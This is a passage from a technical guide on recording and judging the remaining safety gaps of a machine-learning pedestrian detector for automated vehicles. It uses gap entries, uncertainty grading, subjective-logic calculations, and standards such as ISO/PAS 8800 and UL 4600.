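Diverse models, like diverse sensors, help only to the extent that they miss different objects. If two detectors each miss 2 percent of pedestrians and share half of those misses, 1 percent of pedestrians go undetected by both, 25 times the 0.04 percent expected if the misses were independent. Together, the two detectors also produce more false alarms than either does alone.

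For the running example, I would start by adding data targeted at any clear group of misses, then recalibrate each class separately. Neither step changes the detector's speed. A second detector is worth the extra computation only if a test shows that it finds many of the people the first one confidently misses. No confidence signal covers the remaining confident misses, so the lower driving speed beside parked vehicles has to apply even when the detector is confident.

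### Large pretrained models

Instead of training a detector from scratch, a team can adapt a large model that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images and text. Such a model can avoid repeating the omissions in a particular dataset's labels, as Grounding DINO did on KITTI, where correcting the labels raised its score. But the team usually can't inspect all of the original training data, so it can't count the wheelchair users in that data or rule out that the data includes the team's test images.

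The seed test also becomes weaker, because the team can repeat the adaptation with other seeds, but every version inherits the weaknesses of the same pretrained model. An error that appears in all runs may come from pretraining, which the team cannot repeat. Two detectors adapted from the same pretrained model are less diverse than they appear from their different names or architectures.

Adapting a model from few examples can give erratic results. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports three runs of a vision-language model on each of eight datasets. The standard deviation across runs averaged 28 percent of the score, compared with at most about 0.3 percent for the detectors in *Order Matters*. On one dataset of lacrosse scenes, the three runs scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. These were small tasks with low scores, so a detector adapted with many thousands of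 road images should vary less. A team with only a few examples of a rare road user should still run several seeds before crediting an improvement to its new data.

### Driving models without an object list

Grabowsky and colleagues distinguish modular systems, which have a separate perception step, from end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into driving actions. Some newer designs lie in between. The system in *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (2025) reasons about a driving scene in steps but keeps a 3D object detection stage. It gives each object an uncertainty score that combines doubt about its class and orientation. The tests described above still apply to the detection stage.

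Without an object list, the team cannot count missed pedestrians or calibrate the confidence of a bounding box. If the model learned by imitating human drivers, its labels are recorded driving actions, so nobody has to decide explicitly whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The team therefore needs another way to define a misperception.

One option is a paired test, in which the team stages or simulates the same scene with and without a person in the road and compares the planned speed and path. If the person's presence requires braking and the plan doesn't change, the model has in effect missed the person. Several runs with different seeds can then show whether the error is due to chance, as with a detector. Disagreement between their planned paths can serve as a measure of uncertainty, but if every run misses the person, all the paths will go straight ahead and the measured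 uncertainty will be low.

Engineers can also train the model to output an object list alongside its driving action. This helps with diagnosis but doesn't prove that the action depends on the list, because the model could report a pedestrian and still not brake. A separate detector that can trigger braking offers stronger protection, and the team can test it with the methods for a modular system. However, the detector also brings back its own confident errors and false alarms.

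### A gap entry for the trained model

The entry uses the figures from the example with 50,000 decisions. The other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F6: confident misses that remain after checks of the definition, images, labels and coverage |
| Claim affected | The detector reports every pedestrian early enough for the car to stop from 40 km/h |
| Mitigation | More recordings of people pushing bicycles, recalibration for each class, and a planner that treats doubtful decisions as possible pedestrians |
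| Measurement | Five training runs compared person by person, calibration error for each weather and light condition, and the longest run of confident misses in each encounter, all on test data that played no part in choosing the model or threshold |
| Remainder | 300 confident errors in 47,500 accepted decisions (0.63 percent), including four people missed in at least 12 successive frames. All five training runs missed three of the four |
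| Restriction on use | At most 30 km/h beside parked vehicles, whatever the detector's confidence. No increase in speed because confidence is high |
| What would reopen it | A new training run, pretrained base model or confidence threshold, a rise in calibration error in service, or a confident miss on the road |

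## Recording the remaining gaps and judging them together

Each gap entry for the pedestrian detector ends with something the team could not settle, such as rain above 3 mm/h or the 90 boxes on which labelers never agreed. Someone has to decide whether the car may drive with all of these gaps unresolved. That person needs to know which statement in the safety case each gap weakens, how serious the doubt is, and which gaps could cause trouble at the same time.

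### Attaching a gap to the safety case

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues divide a safety case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only the claims, their context and the evidence, for example "the detector reports pedestrians early enough, because the miss rate in the track tests was low enough". The confidence argument explains why each of these steps should be trusted. If engineers mix the two, the reasons why the car is safe become hard to find among remarks about test tools and sample sizes.

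An assurance claim point is a mark on one link of the safety argument that refers the reader to the matching part of the confidence argument. Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains that the mark can concern the context of a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from evidence and sub-claims to a larger claim. The table shows where one gap from each kind of work falls in the running example.

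| Work that left the gap | Gap | Type of point | Link that carries the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | There may be kinds of road user that nobody has considered | Context | From the claim "reports every pedestrian" to the written definition |
| Scene and sensor tests | The team compared simulated dirt with real dirt on one camera only | Evidence | From the claim about dirty lenses to the test results |
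| Labels | About 60 pedestrians in the test set probably have no label | Evidence | From the claim about the miss rate to the test report |
| Data coverage | Most combinations of three conditions have no recordings | Inference | From "works for every pair of conditions" to "works throughout the ODD" |
| Trained model | All five training runs missed the same three people for at least 12 frames | Inference | From "few errors per decision" to "the car stops in time" |

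The remedy depends on the type of point. A larger test set would give a more precise miss rate, but it would not justify inferring from errors per decision that the vehicle will stop in time, because that inference depends on how the misses cluster.

Burton and Herd show that a single safety measure, a monitor that flags out-of-distribution inputs, can raise doubts about context, evidence and inference. The context is doubtful because nobody can say exactly which inputs count as unusual. The evidence is doubtful because such inputs are rare, so tests of the monitor have to use artificial ones. The inference is doubtful because unusual inputs may cause only a small share of the detector's failures. A team that records only "monitor insufficiently tested" would miss the doubts about context and inference.

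In the confidence argument for each point, the team has to give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why they are small enough to accept. For the labels, the grounds are the search of all test images and the second search of a random tenth. The doubts are the roughly 60 unlabeled pedestrians and the 90 disputed boxes. The team can accept them if the detector still meets its requirement at the pessimistic miss rate of 7.6 percent. Otherwise, the team has to change the detector, the requirement or the conditions of use.

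### Grading the gaps

A list of 40 open gaps doesn't help a manager much if a slightly wide confidence interval looks the same as a complete unknown. Burton and Herd therefore grade uncertainty by severity and by level, using levels from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples and remedies in the table apply her levels to the pedestrian detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | What usually helps |
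|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because the world itself varies | Camera noise changes the measured position of a motionless dummy from frame to frame | A better sensor or a safety margin |
| 2 | A number that the team estimates from limited data | About 60 unlabeled pedestrians, with an interval of 22 to 131 | More samples |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and fits the claim | Simulated dirt that the team has checked on only one camera | Another kind of evidence |
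| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | Kinds of road user that nobody has considered | Restrictions on use, and observation in service |

Severity describes how much the team can judge at a given level. Under certainty, the team has full knowledge. Under mild uncertainty, it has enough information for a precise judgment, such as a probability with an interval. Under severe uncertainty, it can make only a partial or imprecise judgment, and under ignorance it can make none.

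A gap can be mild at one level and severe at another. The detector made 300 confident errors in 47,500 accepted decisions, so the 95 percent interval for its error rate is about 0.56 to 0.71 percent if the errors are independent (own arithmetic). This is mild uncertainty at level 2. But nobody knows why all five training runs missed the same three people, which is severe uncertainty at level 4. The entry should give a severity for each level that applies, because a single overall grade would leave out one of these facts.

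Burton and Herd call confidence in an argument high if its assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels. The running example does not meet that standard, and probably no pedestrian detector on an open street could. Their analysis of pedestrian recognition finds potentially severe uncertainty, and possibly ignorance, in the definition of the input space. They recommend restricting the conditions of use and collecting evidence during operation. The grades are therefore more useful for choosing a response than for passing or failing the vehicle. A level 4 gap is worth re-examining if the plan is to "collect more test images" without restricting use.

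### Combining evidence with subjective logic

Grades do not show how far trust in one piece of evidence should fall when another is in doubt. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) propose calculating this with subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that represents missing knowledge as a separate number.

The basic unit is an opinion about a statement. It consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. If r observations support the statement and s contradict it, then

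b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

CUBICS uses the same counting rule. With no observations, u is 1. The expected probability that the statement is true is b + u/2, so half of the uncertainty counts in the statement's favour. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution (a probability distribution for an unknown proportion) with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The lower end of its 95 percent interval is a cautious value to use in a safety case.

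The next step, called trust discounting, weakens an opinion if the evidence behind it is doubtful. Let b₁ and d₁ be the belief and disbelief from a test, and b₂ the belief that the test is trustworthy. The new values are

b = b₂ · b₁

d = b₂ · d₁

u = 1 − b − d

Doubt about the test therefore reduces both belief and disbelief and increases uncertainty. For example, a test with bad labels is weaker evidence both that the detector works and that it fails.

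Suppose a detector must have a recall of at least 98 percent. It passed 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 percent. Auditors checked 1,000 of the labels and found 997 correct. The supplier of the recordings states that they are 99.5 percent representative of the ODD but gives no support for this figure.

The test result and the label audit provide counts, so the formulas apply directly. The supplier's statement contains no counts, so someone has to choose an opinion that expresses it. A belief of 0.99, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.01 have an expected value of 0.99 + 0.01/2 = 99.5 percent, which matches the statement. The table shows the result after each piece of evidence is added (own arithmetic).

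| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test result and labels | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Test result, labels and representativeness | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The expected recall of 98.76 percent is above the target, but the lower bound of 96.3 percent is below it. Before the supplier's statement is included, even the lower bound meets the target. The team should therefore check whether the data is representative before running another 40,000 tests on the same recordings.

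The result depends on how the team translates the supplier's statement into a belief. If the team enters 99.5 percent directly as a belief of 0.995, the expected recall is 99.0 percent and the lower bound is 97.2 percent. The bound is below the target either way, so the team's next step would be the same.

Replacing the judgment with a count would make the result easier to defend. In the frozen-list test on the running example, 2,995 of 3,000 new encounters fitted the list. If the team used that result as evidence of representativeness, the lower bound would rise to 97.7 percent. To raise the bound to 98 percent, the team would need a belief of 0.999, which takes 1,998 supporting observations and none against. But a frozen list checks only whether the types of encounter are familiar, so it measures one part of representativeness. The label figure also contains some judgment, since an auditor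 had to decide what each correct label was.

Herd and Burton applied the method to a classifier that recognizes construction signs on motorways. It recognized 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98 percent. Accounting only for the small sample, they got a lower bound of 95.6 percent on recall. They then discounted the result for calibration error, measured as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The classifier was fairly well calibrated, but the discount still lowered the bound to 94 percent. The paper reports an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the calibration opinion, but its formula gives about 0.004.

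Trust discounting treats a doubtful label as missing information, but label errors often make the detector look better than it is. In the earlier audit, the detector missed 60 percent of the pedestrians without a label, compared with 5 percent of those with one. The team should therefore correct the known errors first and apply the discount only to the remaining doubt. Herd and Burton say that further studies must check how well the resulting distributions match the real statistical uncertainty.

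### Why dependent gaps do not simply add up

The percentages recorded for the gaps cannot meaningfully be added into one figure for the whole detector. The first reason is that they measure different things. The label entry gives a miss rate per frame, the coverage entry gives a share of encounters, and the model entry gives errors per accepted decision.

Gaps measured in the same unit can still overlap. If one gap affects 5 percent of encounters and another affects 4 percent, together they affect between 5 percent (if every encounter affected by the smaller gap is also affected by the larger) and 9 percent (if no encounter is affected by both).

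| Relationship between the gaps | Encounters with at least one | Encounters with both |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 9.0% | 0% |
| They are independent | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| The smaller gap lies entirely within the larger | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Adding the shares gives an upper limit for encounters with at least one gap, which is why the hazardous patterns could be added together in the crash bound. Multiplying the shares is riskier. If the car is in danger only when both gaps occur together, the product is 0.2 percent, but the true figure could be 20 times as high.

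Because the seven sources affect one another, a gap in the definition can distort the labels that the team uses to measure the miss rate. The model gap may then look smaller than it is, and no formula that relies on both measurements being accurate will correct for this.

Pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. Suppose a safety case rests on three tests, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If the tests are independent, the probability that all three mislead the team is one in 1,000. But if all three use the same recordings, and there is a 5 percent chance that these recordings are unrepresentative in a way that spoils every test, the probability is at least 5 percent. Most of the doubt about the three tests together then comes from the shared recordings.

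The running example has a similar weakness in its restrictions. The entries for the scene, the labels, the data coverage and the model all rely on a lower speed beside parked vehicles. The car has to recognize the parked vehicles before it can slow down, so if it failed to recognize them, all four gaps would lose their protection at once. The same would happen if a product manager relaxed the speed limit after seeing an improvement in only one of the four entries. The limit therefore needs its own claim in the safety case, with its own tests and references to all the entries that depend on it.

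The team can find such overlaps by going through the scenarios from the hazard analysis and listing every gap that could apply in each. For a person who steps out from behind a van in front of a low sun, the list includes the hidden legs, the glare, the missing recordings of that combination and the confident misses. The team can then stage that encounter and measure the joint effect rather than guess how four separate percentages combine.

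### Three ways to reach a decision

BMW's approach is the most quantitative of the three. Werling and colleagues identify uncertainties in the hazardous scenarios and in the redundant design, and estimate them from experiments, field data and expert knowledge. A Bayesian network can represent their dependencies, for example by linking heavy rain to both a missed detection and a longer braking distance. Simulating many random cases then gives an estimate of the remaining risk, and a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect it most.

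Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* describes such a network for a vehicle that cuts in ahead of an automated one. A crash model converts each simulated outcome into one of five injury levels, from no impact to a fatality. The analysts change one variable at a time, with the others held at several settings, and calculate how much the risk changes. They use the variables with the largest effect to decide which data to collect.

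A simple redundant design shows why this is useful. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of pedestrians independently, and a shared cause makes both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. The joint miss rate is then

0.0001 + 0.9999 · 0.01 · 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

If the team has underestimated one detector's miss rate by 0.001, the joint rate rises by only about 0.00001. Underestimating the probability of the shared cause by the same amount raises the joint rate by almost 0.001, to six times its original value (own arithmetic). The team should therefore focus its data collection on the shared cause, even though its probability seems the smallest of the three. However, the network can't reveal a shared cause that nobody has drawn in it.

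Waymo's approach to its safety case includes recording counter-arguments. For the claim that the detector works throughout the ODD, one counter-argument might be that it has never encountered a wheelchair user in front of a low sun. The team must then answer the counter-argument with evidence, restrict the claim, or leave the matter open for the people who decide on release. Recording counter-arguments helps counteract confirmation bias, and it suits level 4 gaps because the team doesn't have to assign them a probability.

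It is harder to tell when the list of doubts is long enough. Herd and Burton describe a scoring method from earlier work that divides the number of eliminated doubts by the total. Eliminating three of five doubts gives 3/5, but they stress that this does not mean 60 percent confidence. Adding five trivial doubts and eliminating them all would raise the score to 8/10 without making the car safer.

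In a qualitative review, a group of experts reads the safety case and judges whether the gaps, taken together, are tolerable. This method needs the least preparation and lets the experts consider unquantified factors, such as whether operators will keep the cameras clean. However, its results depend heavily on which experts take part. Two groups may reach different decisions from the same record, and a later reader may not be able to tell why.

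For most teams, it seems best to start with counter-arguments and a review, and to add a network for the few scenarios in which several gaps occur together and the team has data on how they interact. A network of the whole vehicle needs far more data than a small team is likely to have. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the environment and the system because they allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete. They still expect some uncertainty to remain, so they want developers to repeat the assessment and be open about how strong each claim is.

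### The objection to confidence numbers

A confidence calculation can look more objective than it is. Burton and Herd raise this objection to quantitative methods in general, because the methods need reliable confidence values for the parts of an argument and people often have to supply those values by judgment. In the worked example, the lower bound of 96.3 percent is given to three digits, but its largest source of doubt is an opinion that someone chose to fit an unsupported statement.

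*A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) partly addresses this problem by using subjective logic, which lets experts express a judgment in words and record their lack of knowledge separately. In the paper's example, experts consider it "very likely" that a camera is working within its intended conditions and have "high confidence" in that judgment. The method translates this into a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075. A reviewer can dispute these numbers more easily than an unexplained "acceptable".

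The same example also supports the objection. The sign classifier's expected success rate is 97.9 percent if the camera assumptions hold, and the expected probability that they hold is 91.1 percent. Nobody knows whether the system will notice when they fail, so the table of inputs gives an expected value of 50 percent for that case. The rule of total probability then gives

0.911 · 0.979 + 0.089 · 0.5 = 93.6 percent

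but the paper reports 98 percent. The difference appears to come from a default value in the method, called the base rate, which determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the claim. The published result fits a base rate of about 0.98. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower bound would fall from 89.6 to about 80 percent (own arithmetic). A setting that few reviewers would think to check therefore matters more than most of the evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work by Graydon and Holloway, that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes.

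An expert who calls the supplier's data "sufficiently representative" is still making the same guess, without putting a number on it. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety argument for machine learning needs both quantitative and qualitative assertions, since even a sound statistical result rests on qualitative assumptions about the environment.

A reasonable compromise is to mark every input as measured or judged, state all default values, and vary the judged inputs over the range that reviewers consider plausible. If the decision stays the same throughout the range, the exact numbers matter little. If it changes, the team can use the calculation to decide what to investigate, but not to justify the release.

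### What standards and guidance ask developers to record

Four documents are especially relevant to these records. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the safety of the whole automated driving system. UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition (2023), covers safety cases for autonomous products. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is free guidance from the University of York. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is a journal version of AMLAS.

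| Document | Main records | Use for the gap entries |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI system, with evidence on requirements, datasets, safety analyses, tests and operation | Connects gaps in the data and the model to AI safety requirements |
| ISO/TS 5083 | A safety case for the whole automated driving system, including its design, testing and operation | Shows whether other parts of the vehicle make up for a perception gap |
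| UL 4600 | Claims, arguments and evidence, reasons for omitting expected topics, and indicators that show in service whether a claim still holds | Turns "what would reopen it" into a measurement with a threshold |
| AMLAS | Arguments and logs for each stage, from the safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment | Supplies the history behind an entry, such as why the team excluded certain recordings |

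UL 4600's indicators help most directly with reopening a gap. In the running example, an indicator could be the number of pedestrians the detector first reports at less than 28 m even though they were visible earlier. If that number exceeds its threshold, the claim about early detection is in doubt, even without a crash.

AMLAS is probably the easiest place for a perception team to start because it follows the order of machine-learning work, but it can't replace the vehicle-level documents. Burton and Herd note that the guidance stresses that safety considerations for a learned component are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context.

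The safety case should name the edition of each document it follows, because the requirements can change during the life of a vehicle. ISO normally reviews technical specifications (TS) and publicly available specifications (PAS) within about three years.

### Signs of a poor record

A reviewer can find many weak entries without knowing much about neural networks.

- **No owner.** The seven fields of the gap entry do not include one, so the team should add a name and a date for the next check. "Perception team" is too vague, because nobody in particular will notice when the field data reach the threshold.
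- **No restriction on use, and no reason for its absence.** Some gaps need no restriction, but the entry should explain why. If it only says "monitor in service", the people on the street bear the risk while the team collects the data.
- **A restriction that the car cannot carry out.** "Avoid streets with wheelchair users" is one example.
- **No condition for reopening.** "Review as necessary" is no condition at all. "Two late detections of the same kind in 10,000 km" gives the owner something to check.
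- **A percentage without a count.** A miss rate of zero could come from 30 encounters or 30,000, and by the 3/n rule the upper limits are 10 percent and 0.01 percent.
- **Only good news.** If every remainder is "none" and every reopened entry closes again without a change to the car, the team may be looking only for supporting evidence.

A reviewer can also pick a recent miss from the field data and ask which entry covers it. If the team can't find an entry, or finds one that nobody reopened, the record no longer influences how the car drives.
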